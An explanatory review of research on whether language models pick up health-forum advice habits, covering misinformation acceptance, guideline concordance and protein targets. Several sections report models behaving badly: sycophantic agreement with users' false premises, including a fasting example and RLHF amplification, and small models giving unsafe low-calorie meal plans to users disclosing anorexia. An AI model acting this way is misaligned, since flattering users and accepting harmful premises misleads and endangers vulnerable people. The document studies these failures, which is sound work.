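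If the ratio is the better guide, however, even an infrequent claim can reach a model's answers as long as it goes unchallenged, as Jia and colleagues conclude. This matters for peer advice because journalists and health agencies focus on rebutting dangerous myths, and few of them write pages disputing a running forum's advice on how long to rest a sore knee. Such routine advice could well have a higher support ratio than anything in the table, though nobody seems to have measured it. Personal testimony can also lower the ratio for true claims. In Dolma, 17% of the documents taking a side oppose the statement that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles, and the opposition comes from anecdotes.

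### Disease associations in The Pile

A larger comparison of training text and model output gives the premise less support. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) studied which groups of people language models associate with 89 diseases. It used The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus, and Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on that corpus, so the models could be compared with their actual training text.

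The researchers counted how often each disease appeared in the corpus within 250 tokens of words for three gender groups and six racial or ethnic groups. To test the models, they wrote ten template sentences stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a given group, and recorded how strongly each model favoured each version. For each disease, this gave one ranking of the groups from the corpus and one from each model. For 15 of the diseases, official US survey data supplied another ranking by real prevalence. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

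Tau against real prevalence was near zero at every model size, for both gender and race. The models' rankings were usually closer to The Pile's rankings than to real prevalence, especially for gender. But for race and ethnicity, the group mentioned most often with a disease in The Pile was generally a poor predictor of the group that the model ranked highest. Indigenous people ranked second from last in The Pile for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all of them. For gender, larger models followed The Pile less closely than smaller ones did. Chen and colleagues also tested widely used open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and none had a tau above 0.35 against real prevalence.

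These results are evidence against the simplest version of the premise, in which a model's output mirrors how often words occur together. They provide little evidence about the support ratio, because a page adds to the count for women whether it reports that a disease is rare or common in women. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their word search couldn't distinguish "white" as a racial category from "white" in "white blood cells". The models' preference for a sentence may also depend on how common the word for a group is in general. Still, the study gives reason for caution about blaming the corpus for a wrong answer, because these models were often wrong in ways that the counts would not have predicted.

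### How a model can keep voices apart

Developers usually discard a page's web address before training, so the model must infer from the text alone whether it came from a health agency or a message board. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training, without training the model to predict the name itself. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average score of an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

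The researchers could also use the addresses to change the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model got 54.7% of questions right with no address before them. It got 60.9% right after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases. As the weighted average predicts, evidence about the source shifts the answer towards what that source would publish.

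Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string and got the same average score. Apparently, the model only had to learn which documents belonged together, not recognise Wikipedia's name. Addresses barely changed the average score of the model trained without them (55.8% with, 55.7% without), although Wikipedia's address reduced toxic output from both models. The researchers trained each model only once and did not study how metadata interacts with fine-tuning, which every chatbot goes through.

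Later experiments make the method look less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the earlier gain from the two-stage procedure, possibly because they used different data and tests. Mixing pages with and without addresses throughout training helped only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, the average score was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary model. Labels for a page's educational quality, topic or format did not speed up training, though researchers could use topic and format labels afterwards to steer the output. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that full addresses help more than site names alone, and that more detailed labels lead models to represent a document's topic more clearly.

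*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden context from a small amount of text. A question like "how much protein should i eat" provides very little text and no label. A model that relied on web addresses during training to tell forums from health agencies might therefore be worse at making that distinction when it answers such a question than one trained without them.

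#### Learning which sources are reliable

A model can tell sources apart without giving them different weight. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can also lead a model to weight sources differently. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", together with questions and answers about each alias. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't.

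In a second round, the model saw new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but no questions or answers about them. It then answered test questions more accurately about aliases that had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned more from the statements with that tag. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. When the questions asked directly who an alias referred to, a brand-new tag worked better than the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

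If something similar happens in pretraining, models could learn to absorb more from a guideline than from a forum. But in this experiment, a source was "reliable" if it helped predict other training text, whether or not it was true. A lifting forum that repeats the one-gram rule is very useful for predicting the text of thousands of other fitness pages, so popular advice could count as reliable simply because it is popular. The experiment used artificial statements and fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish how strong either tendency is on real web pages.

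#### Clusters of truthful speakers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models group sources that tend to be right. For instance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the BBC share a formal style and many beliefs, so a model could represent them as one "truthful persona". It could then apply that persona to a topic even if its training text contains little on that topic from either source.

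They offer two observations from TruthfulQA in support. A simple classifier could use Alpaca's internal state, after the model had processed the question but before it began answering, to partly predict whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.65, so the signal was real but weak. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers also raised the share of truthful responses to unrelated questions from 39% to 74% as rated by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% as rated by the researchers. Truthfulness improved even in categories they had left out of the fine-tuning, including a set of specialist subjects that contained health and nutrition. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness.

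Part of that gain may come from the test itself. The researchers note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so a model can improve just by learning to answer "no". On a separate collection of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic from artificial speakers, some of whom used the wrong meaning for an operator. In one version, two speakers were mostly right about everything and two were mostly wrong. In another, each speaker was right about different operators. A classifier could predict whether the model's next answer would be correct much more easily in the first version, where the truthful speakers formed a group. Real health sources mix the two cases. A forum may give excellent advice about living with a colostomy bag and terrible advice about vaccines, so a single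 judgement about forums would be wrong some of the time. Unreliable sources can also easily copy the style of reliable ones. For example, a supplement shop can add a references section to its website.

### False claims in posts and clinical notes

A 2026 *Lancet Digital Health* study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues found that models accepted 9% of false claims in Reddit-style language and 46% of those in discharge notes. The overall rate was about one in three. Live Science reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, whereas *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, refers to nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

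According to Mount Sinai, the researchers took real discharge notes and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from the oesophagus. The Reddit material consisted of common health myths collected from the site, and a third set contained 300 short scenarios written by doctors. The researchers also varied the framing within each set, from neutral to emotional or leading. By this account, the notes and posts differed in their claims as well as in the surrounding text, although Live Science describes the comparison as the "exact same claim" in two styles.

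This leaves at least two explanations for the gap. Models may treat clinical language as a sign of authority, as Omar suggests. Or they may reject common myths because the training text contains many pages debunking them, and accept recommendations that researchers made up for a test because it contains none debunking those. The second explanation would fit the idea that the support ratio matters, and it doesn't require the model to respond to style. A discharge note also surrounds its one false sentence with many true ones, which may make the error harder to spot. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to write the same myths as clinical notes and the same fabricated recommendations as Reddit posts.

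The study's tests of rhetorical framing offer some evidence that authority plays a role, but accounts of them conflict. HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most fallacious arguments made models less likely to accept a claim, while appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to. Live Science, however, lists an endorsement from "a senior clinician with 20 years of experience" among the framings that made models less likely to accept a claim. Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that GPT models were the least susceptible, while the rate for others reached 63.6%.

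Whatever caused the gap, the 9% rate is evidence that models don't simply repeat forum claims, but only for myths well known enough to have attracted rebuttals. Much peer advice, such as the one-gram rule, is neither well known nor clearly false, and models may treat it quite differently.

A low acceptance rate for forum posts would also offer less protection if developers rewrite the posts before training, as the developers of Olmo 3 did when they turned Reddit posts into flashcards. If models discount a claim partly because it looks like something from Reddit, they would be more likely to accept the same claim from a flashcard.

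## Habits of peer advice and whether models show them

A chatbot can get every fact right and still follow a forum's advice norms, such as how long to wait before seeing a doctor. Suppose a runner asks about a knee that has hurt for three weeks, and the relevant guideline recommends seeing a doctor now. The chatbot might list the likely causes correctly but suggest two more weeks of rest.

Researchers can check a false belief against the evidence, but an advice norm also depends on how someone weighs risk, cost and worry. To check a model's answer for a norm, researchers have to choose a guideline and compare the answer with it. They also have to read the whole answer, because a norm often shows in what the answer leaves out.

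Six norms are common in peer advice. The examples are invented.

| Norm | Example of the habit |
|---|---|
| Default targets | Telling anyone who asks about protein to eat a gram per pound |
| When to seek care | Suggesting more rest for a knee that has hurt for weeks |
| Anecdote as evidence | Recommending magnesium for sleep because it worked for the poster |
| Tolerance of risk | Explaining how to get through a five-day fast rather than advising against it |
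| Supportive tone | Praising someone's discipline before asking whether the diet is wise |
| Accepting the premise | Answering "Which detox tea is best?" with the name of a tea |

Each of these habits is sometimes appropriate. Doctors should be supportive too, and some health services teach people who use drugs how to reduce the harm. A habit produces a forum-leaning error only when the guideline recommends something else for that person.

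### How accurate peer advice is

The harm a model could do by copying forums depends on how bad their advice is. On everyday complaints, that advice is better than its reputation. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) compared six months of advice on two parenting forums with reference works for clinicians. About half of the advice agreed with the references, and far less contradicted them. On much of the rest, often about natural remedies, the references had no evidence either way. Farrell also cites an earlier study of a type 2 diabetes forum for retired people, where most advice fully matched best-practice guidelines. The advice was worse in *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board*, which covers 82 pieces of advice among people with implanted defibrillators.

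| Forum | Agreed | Disagreed | Agreed, as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyCenter (childhood ailments) | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| What to Expect (childhood ailments) | 47% | 6% | 88% |
| Retired people's forum (type 2 diabetes) | 74% | 9% | 89% |
| Defibrillator message board | 50% | 24% | 67% |

The last column resembles a support ratio, and it suggests that sound advice is usually the majority view on these topics. On most topics where Farrell found refuted advice, other parents had given supported advice. If errors are scattered like that, a model that learned the most common answer would be right more often than the average poster. However, Farrell coded all the posts alone and is a librarian, not a clinician.

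The quality of online peer advice varies by disease. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 articles and found more reports of poor or mixed information than of good. Most advice about heart failure was low quality, and some posters confirmed wrong diagnoses. Most advice about sickle cell disease was medically inaccurate. Information about HIV was reasonably good, and endometriosis groups contained little misinformation.

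Two studies of mental health forums seem to conflict. *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety* (Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,065 posts from r/mentalhealth, each with its top-ranked comment. It concluded that the advice mostly matched clinical guidelines, though comments on crises sometimes lacked the urgency that guidelines call for. *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* found misinformation in 57% of factual statements in online mental health communities and in 45% of statements about how to do something.

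The two teams measured different things. Takizawa and colleagues compared 26 types of advice with guidelines, so "ask about medication" can count as aligned even if a particular comment gets the medication wrong. They also looked only at top-ranked comments. The other team judged individual statements and found that misinformation varied by type, appearing in only 9% of emotional support and in none of the calls to action. People on forums may therefore be much better at suggesting what kind of thing to do than at explaining why or how.

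The top-voted answer is not reliably the right one. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, three dermatologists looked at 300 skin questions on Reddit. For 31% of them, the top comment proposed a diagnosis that none of the three had given, although all three dermatologists agreed with each other on only 52%. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* compared Reddit with the British forums Mumsnet and Patient, and Reddit received the most top ratings and also the most bottom ratings.

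These numbers are limited evidence about nutrition, because Farrell left out nutrition questions and Treadgold and colleagues left out dieting groups. The closest available studies cover other kinds of site. *#Fail* found that almost half of the nutrition posts by popular Australian Instagram accounts contained inaccuracies, and that the poorer posts attracted more engagement. *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages*, a systematic review, found that commercial sites agreed least with official guidelines and that advice on weight loss was the least accurate. Commercial pages and blogs outnumber forum threads in web corpora, so inaccuracies on those sites may be a bigger concern for a model's diet advice than those on parenting forums.

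### Default targets and diet language

Following a default target means adopting a number or choosing a product because other people do. *Identifying and assessing views among physically-active adult gym members in Israel* quotes someone who says they choose highly rated supplements and probably take "what the majority of people take".

The most direct evidence that models have defaults of this kind comes from research on eating disorders. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts, each joining a context ("I want to eat well") to a request ("Give me a recommendation of what to eat today"). Either part could be neutral or risky. Risky contexts included a disclosure of anorexia, and risky requests included one for a day's meals under 1,000 calories. They gave the prompts to three small open models from 2024, versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama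 with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They then searched the replies for "food noise", language that can encourage intrusive thoughts about food. Their word lists include calorie counts, restriction, diet-culture terms and ways to feel full. Nearly all replies that complied with the request contained food noise, even when both halves of the prompt were neutral, so someone who only wanted to eat well often got the vocabulary of dieting. Replies contained much more of it when the request mentioned calories at all.

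This is suggestive, but the word lists are broad. They also include common "healthy" foods and cooking methods, which almost any answer to "what should I eat today?" would mention. Pucci and colleagues built the first version of the lists from model replies, and they didn't count the same words in advice from dietitians or in forum posts. Without those comparisons, the results can't establish that the models' language about food resembles forum posts more than dietitians' advice.

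The safety ratings are easier to interpret. A clinician who specialises in eating disorders, one of the researchers, judged 268 of the replies.

| Context and request | Full refusals, all prompts (Qwen / Gemma / Llama) | Advice judged unsafe, clinician's sample (Qwen / Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 0% / 5% / 0% | 4% / 32% / 30% |
| Risky request only | 0% / 2% / 16% | 71% / 71% / 71% |
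| Risky context only | 46% / 94% / 46% | 91% / no advice / 67% |
| Both risky | 70% / 83% / 97% | 68% / 0% / 90% |

Each of the clinician's figures is based on 23 replies or fewer. Automatic detection counted Qwen as refusing 46% and 70% of the prompts with a risky context, but the clinician's sample of 45 of its replies to such prompts contains no full refusals. Either the sample was unusual or the detector was unreliable for Qwen.

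Pucci and colleagues suggest that web text from communities that treat extreme dieting as normal may be one source of the problem, but they did not test this. All three models had also been fine-tuned, so the researchers can't separate the effects of the training corpus from those of fine-tuning. They also didn't ask the models for protein or fasting targets.

### Seeking care and admitting limits

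Models differ most clearly from forums in how often they recommend seeing a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 short mental health cases, each in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and the person concerned. They asked 41 models five questions about each version, three times per question, for a total of 35,055 answers. Models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians.

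Peers suggest professional help far less often. Takizawa and colleagues classified about a third of the actionable comments on r/mentalhealth as recommending it, but they seem to have given each comment only one category, which would miss a referral in a comment mainly about something else. On the two parenting forums Farrell studied, 13.7% of replies on What to Expect and 26.5% on the other suggested getting medical attention. But What to Expect had about five replies per health question, so a parent there would have roughly an even chance of seeing at least one such suggestion if replies were independent (1 − 0.863⁵ ≈ 0.52).

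The 95% figure doesn't show that models recommend professional help at the right threshold. A model that ends every answer with "consider talking to a professional" gives a person with a mild problem and a person in danger the same signal. The figure is also rough. Another model counted the referrals, and human coders who checked a sample agreed with one another on only 77% of answers and found fewer referrals than the model had. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models have simply copied forums' reluctance to refer, at least in mental health.

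In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions from the public to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers with disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. They did not count suggestions to see a doctor, so a model that gave no disclaimers could still have referred every user to one.

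That decline starts from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimer rate ranged from 81% on mental health to 0.3% on drug safety. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, where every question was about mental health, a version of the same model gave a disclaimer in only 12% of answers to patients. The rate evidently depends heavily on wording and on how disclaimers are counted. Some models still give disclaimers often. Across the 41 models, disclaimers appeared in 11% of answers, with 21 models below 2% and Qwen 3.5 Plus at 91%. xAI's Grok 3 gave none in the earlier study, but its Grok 4.3 gave them in more than half of answers to patients.

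Web text changes slowly, so it can't easily explain swings this large between releases. The swings look more like the result of choices developers make in later training, although the companies don't publish enough to confirm this.

### Anecdotes, risk and tone

Forum users often support their advice with personal experience. Patients in *Online peer support in rheumatology* valued hearing about others' experiences, but the researchers also heard that support groups make it hard to tell a personal story from advice that applies to others. Research cited in *You get to know the people and whether they're talking sense* found that readers judged forum information by how similar the poster seemed to them rather than by its credibility.

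Models mostly do not write as if from personal experience, as peers do. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) found that replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Mistral lacked the personal narratives of human ones. The difference remains even when researchers prompt models to sound like peers. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026), words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of replies in online communities, but 1.7% of replies from Llama and 0.2% of those from GPT when prompted this way. Human replies also used two to three times as much language about the past as the models' replies.

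Counting pronouns can't show whether anecdotes influenced a model's recommendation. "Many people find that magnesium helps" contains no first person but could still be based only on posts by people who took magnesium. To test for that influence, researchers would need to check whether, among supplements that are equally ineffective in trials, models more often recommend the ones that are popular in testimonials.

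Risk tolerance varies between forums and between models. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, four psychiatrists rated posts on a Polish drug forum, and the average rating was 35.67, near the middle of the 13-to-65 scale. On the defibrillator board, five of the 15 pieces of advice about restricting activity were inappropriate for most patients.

Current models can be cautious with medicines. Flathers and colleagues found 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, for generalised anxiety. All but two included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a note that the drug wasn't a first choice. When models mentioned antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians but only 4 of 82 to patients and caregivers. The small models that Pucci and colleagues tested were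 much less careful with food. They usually supplied the 1,000-calorie meal plan, and the clinician judged 71% of the advice in that group unsafe.

Supportive tone is the norm that models show most plainly. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that both users and therapists rated model answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025) recounts the best-known comparison of this kind, in which Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

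That result doesn't hold for every audience. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals asked about complex drug treatment, and ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors three to eight times as often as physicians' answers. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* reports that patients with inflammatory bowel disease found more emotional depth in doctors' replies, while physicians saw no difference.

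Ratings of this sort are also less reliable than they look. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had clinicians score AI answers to r/AskDocs questions and three other kinds of material on four-point scales. Two clinicians gave the same score between 31% and 53% of the time, depending on the material.

A warm tone is weak evidence that forums influenced a model's answers. Forums are supportive, but so are good nurses, and a company that wants customers to return has reason to train its chatbot to be friendly.

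### Accepting the asker's premise

Forums differ in which premises they accept. *Large Language Model–Based Analysis of Statin Therapy Discussions and Sentiment* found that scepticism about cholesterol, which conflicts with guidelines, was more common in dietary communities such as r/keto, and that forums for stroke and heart attack survivors had the most clinically relevant content. Members only occasionally correct one another. The mental health communities in the misinformation study contained 401 statements with misinformation and 83 corrections.

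Models also accept the premises built into questions, as the questions about chelation and microchips showed. Pucci and colleagues found that Qwen complied more when the user falsely claimed professional authority. Researchers use "sycophancy" for the general tendency to agree with what a user says or implies, even when it's wrong. This tendency can also be explained without forums.

A user might tell two chatbots, "I've been fasting 20 hours a day and feel great, should I go to 24?" and hear from both that their body is adapting well and that 24 hours is a natural next step. The first chatbot learned this from fasting forums, where it is the usual answer. The second never trained on a forum, but its raters preferred replies that agreed with them, so it learned to agree. Because the replies are identical, grading them against a guideline can't show which chatbot learned from forums and which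 from raters. But removing forum text would help only with the first, and retraining the raters only with the second.

In real models the two causes probably combine. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training on human preferences can strengthen a tendency the model already has. The standard version of that training also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. For a choice between an agreeable answer and a corrective one, the best solution is:

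odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(Δr / β)

Here Δr is the extra reward for the agreeable answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model agrees 20% of the time before this stage (odds of 0.25) and that Δr/β is 1.5. Training multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so the model then agrees 53% of the time. If cleaner web text had cut the initial rate to 5%, the final rate would be 19%. If the raters had been indifferent, the rate would have stayed at 20%. Either change removes most of the problem, so there may be no single answer to whether the corpus or the raters caused it.

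### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Researchers can still measure how much each cause contributes by changing one thing at a time.

| Comparison | If the corpus is responsible | If the raters are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after fine-tuning | The habit is there from the start | It appears or grows afterwards |
| Same case in forum style and clinical style | Forum style brings it out, even before fine-tuning | It follows what the user wants to hear, in either style |
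| Forum text removed, same fine-tuning | It weakens | It stays |
| Different raters, same corpus | It stays | It weakens |

Several studies have compared sycophancy at different stages of training, with mixed results. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on instructions made Google's PaLM models more likely to repeat a user's opinions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, while another showed no clear trend. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one early study found sycophancy in models with only pretraining, but that this result didn't hold for OpenAI's models. It also describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which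 answer people preferred.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) has the most relevant result for health questions. It found that models without fine-tuning held their position better when a user disagreed, which suggests that fine-tuning makes models more likely to give way. For questions with a false premise, however, it found no clear difference between models before and after fine-tuning. Accepting the premise of "Which detox tea is best?" and giving in to an argument about detox tea may therefore have different causes.

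In Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining built most of the mechanism behind sycophantic agreement and fine-tuning strengthened it, which supports the idea of amplification. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Seven of the ten early-layer heads with the most influence on agreement were the same before and after fine-tuning, as were nine of the ten in later layers. The strongest early heads had more than twice the effect after fine-tuning.

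Flathers and colleagues' audit is the largest test of changed register. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medication, models recommended it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. When asked only what they would recommend, they named it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. This result separates knowledge from norms especially well, because the models had the fact available for both audiences but followed different rules about whether to volunteer it.

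The audit can't show where that rule came from. The clinician's version names the diagnosis, while the patient's describes symptoms in casual, misspelled prose, so the two differ in content as well as style. A patient also can't write a prescription, which makes a different answer reasonable. All 41 models were finished products, so either kind of training could have taught them to answer patients differently.

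An easier test would have the user hope for an answer that contradicts the forum's advice. A lifter could ask the model, "I'm sure 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram is plenty for building muscle, right?" A model that repeats gym forums should answer with a gram per pound, while one that learned to please its raters should agree with the lifter. If the lifter hopes to hear a gram per pound, as in most real conversations, both models should give that answer.

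No study seems to have removed peer advice from a training corpus, retrained the model with the same fine-tuning, and measured the effect on any of the six norms. The experiment that corrupted a tiny share of training text also changed the corpus, but it tested the effect of false medical claims. Some open corpora already label text by topic and format, so a team could run this experiment on a small model by removing health forums and blogs, then ask the model when to see a doctor about a sore knee.

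## What it means for advice to agree with a guideline

Whether a chatbot's answer counts as a forum-leaning error depends on which guideline researchers compare it with. Suppose an 80-kilogram adult asks how much protein to eat, and the chatbot answers "about 110 grams a day". That amount fits the current US dietary guidelines, but it is far above an older US allowance that still stands and above the limit that kidney specialists advise for many people with kidney disease.

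### Defining concordance

An answer is concordant if it matches what a named guideline recommends for the person asking. A model's guideline concordance is the share of its answers that are concordant. A tester has to name the guideline and its edition, check that the person belongs to the population the guideline covers, and note how strong the recommendation is.

To agree with a guideline, advice must match the strength of the recommendation as well as its content, and strength is easy to overlook. KDIGO (2024), an international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease, uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones, and adds a letter from A to D for the certainty of the evidence. For adults in stages G3 to G5 of chronic kidney disease, which run from moderate loss of function to kidney failure, it suggests 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight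 a day, graded 2C (a weak recommendation on low-certainty evidence). Telling an 80-kilogram patient "You must never eat more than 64 grams of protein a day" gets the number right but doesn't agree with the guideline, because it turns a suggestion into an order.

Concordance also differs from accuracy, safety and agreement with the newest research. If a chatbot advises a healthy lifter to eat a gram of protein per pound of body weight each day, the answer departs from the US guidelines. But that amount is the upper confidence limit in the 2018 meta-analysis on muscle gain, so a tester who used that research as the standard might accept it. The amount is probably safe, too. National Academies Press' *Protein and Amino Acids* describes the risk of harm from too much protein in food as very low, though the data were too thin to set an upper limit. An answer can also be accurate without matching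 the guidelines. The Recommended Dietary Allowance is 0.8 grams per kilogram, but that figure is the wrong answer for someone who asks for the current US goal.

### Protein for an 80-kilogram adult

| Source | Applies to | Grams per kilogram | Grams a day at 80 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Dietary Allowance | Healthy adults | 0.8 | 64 |
| US dietary guidelines, 2025–2030 | General public | 1.2–1.6 | 96–128 |
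| One gram per pound | People who lift weights | 2.2 | 176 |
| KDIGO, suggested intake | Adults with kidney disease, stages G3–G5 | 0.8 | 64 |
| KDIGO, intake not to exceed | Adults whose kidney disease is at risk of progressing | 1.3 | 104 |

The figure of 64 grams appears twice with different meanings. The allowance meets the needs of 97 to 98% of healthy people. The estimated average requirement, which meets the needs of half of them, is 0.66 grams per kilogram, or 53 grams. A healthy person who eats 110 grams has only exceeded the allowance, but someone whose kidney disease may progress has exceeded KDIGO's limit.

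Whether advice agrees with a guideline also depends on the year. According to PBS's *Why nutrition experts are wary of new federal dietary guidelines*, the US dietary guidelines and other sources recommended 0.8 grams per kilogram for decades. A chatbot that gave a healthy American a target of 64 grams therefore agreed with the guidelines in December 2025 but not a month later. A tester who named the allowance as the standard could still mark the answer correct.

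The gym rule can fall within a third official US measure, the National Academies' advice that adults get 10 to 35% of their calories from protein. Protein has about 4 calories per gram, so on 2,000 calories a day the range is 50 to 175 grams, and the gym rule's 176 is one gram too high. On 2,500 calories, the range is 63 to 219 grams, which includes the gym rule's amount. But the same National Academies chapter suggests no extra protein for healthy adults who exercise, citing a lack of compelling evidence that they need it.

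The right protein target also varies among people with kidney disease. KDIGO advises doctors to consider higher targets for frail older adults and not to restrict protein in children. For willing adults at risk of kidney failure, doctors can consider prescribing 0.3 to 0.4 grams of protein per kilogram with supplements, under close supervision. For someone who weighs 80 kilograms, that is 24 to 32 grams of protein from food. A chatbot that asks about age, frailty and the stage of the disease may be following the guideline better than one that immediately replies "64 grams".

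### Conflicts, changes and gaps

Two pieces of health advice can conflict even when both are correct. *Scope of Pre-trained Language Models for Detecting Conflicting Health Information* (Gatto, Basak and Preum, 2022) calls a conflict "conditional" if it arises only for some people. For example, eating dark green vegetables is good general advice, but suddenly eating more of some of them can interfere with the blood thinner warfarin. The conflict between the US protein goal and KDIGO's limit is also conditional, and it mostly disappears once the tester specifies whether the person has kidney disease. The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* tell people with a chronic disease to ask a health professional whether they need to adapt the advice.

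Advice can also change when an organisation simplifies it. KDIGO's guideline for doctors suggests maintaining 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram a day, while its summary for patients, KDIGO (2025), gives 0.8 grams or less. An 80-kilogram patient who eats 40 grams a day is following the summary as written. But *Dietary Protein Intake Recommendations for Patients* warns that in stages 3 to 5, eating less than 0.6 grams per kilogram (48 grams for this patient) or more than 1.3 is potentially hazardous.

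Describing the person in more detail does not resolve a dispute over which advice is official. *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, explains that before 2025, a committee of outside experts spent one to two years reviewing the evidence on a new US vaccine before it was licensed. In January 2026, federal officials changed the childhood schedule to resemble Denmark's, apparently without following the usual process. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026), an openly critical account, reports that a court blocked the changes in March after the American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued. The government appealed. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*, recommends fewer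 vaccines for most children.

A chatbot that listed the vaccines on the Danish schedule would have agreed throughout with official advice in Denmark. In the United States, it would have roughly agreed with the federal schedule from January until March. Whether it would agree now depends on whether the tester counts an executive order as a guideline.

The protein goal has a clearer legal status, but researchers dispute the evidence for it. In July 2026, the American Society for Nutrition's *Authors review the evidence behind updated protein guidance* summarised a journal article on the new range. According to the article, the evidence supports higher protein intake for weight management but doesn't justify a higher target for all Americans. AAFP's *Dietary Guidelines for 2025–2030* passes the goal on to family doctors. A target of 110 grams for a healthy adult who isn't trying to lose weight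 therefore agrees with the guidelines but is higher than some nutrition researchers think the evidence supports.

Some questions have no guideline answer. The US guidelines favour oils such as olive oil, list butter and beef tallow as other options, and state that more research is needed on which fats best support long-term health. A tester can use these guidelines to check whether a meal plan keeps saturated fat within their limit of 10% of calories, but not to grade a ranking of every fat by its effect on lifespan.

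### When patients were ahead: graded exercise

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a long-term illness in which even modest activity can worsen symptoms for days or weeks. Graded exercise therapy starts at a level of activity the patient can manage and increases it in fixed steps. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE reverses advice on exercise therapy for treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* reports that in 2007 NICE recommended offering graded exercise therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy or both to people with mild or moderate ME/CFS.

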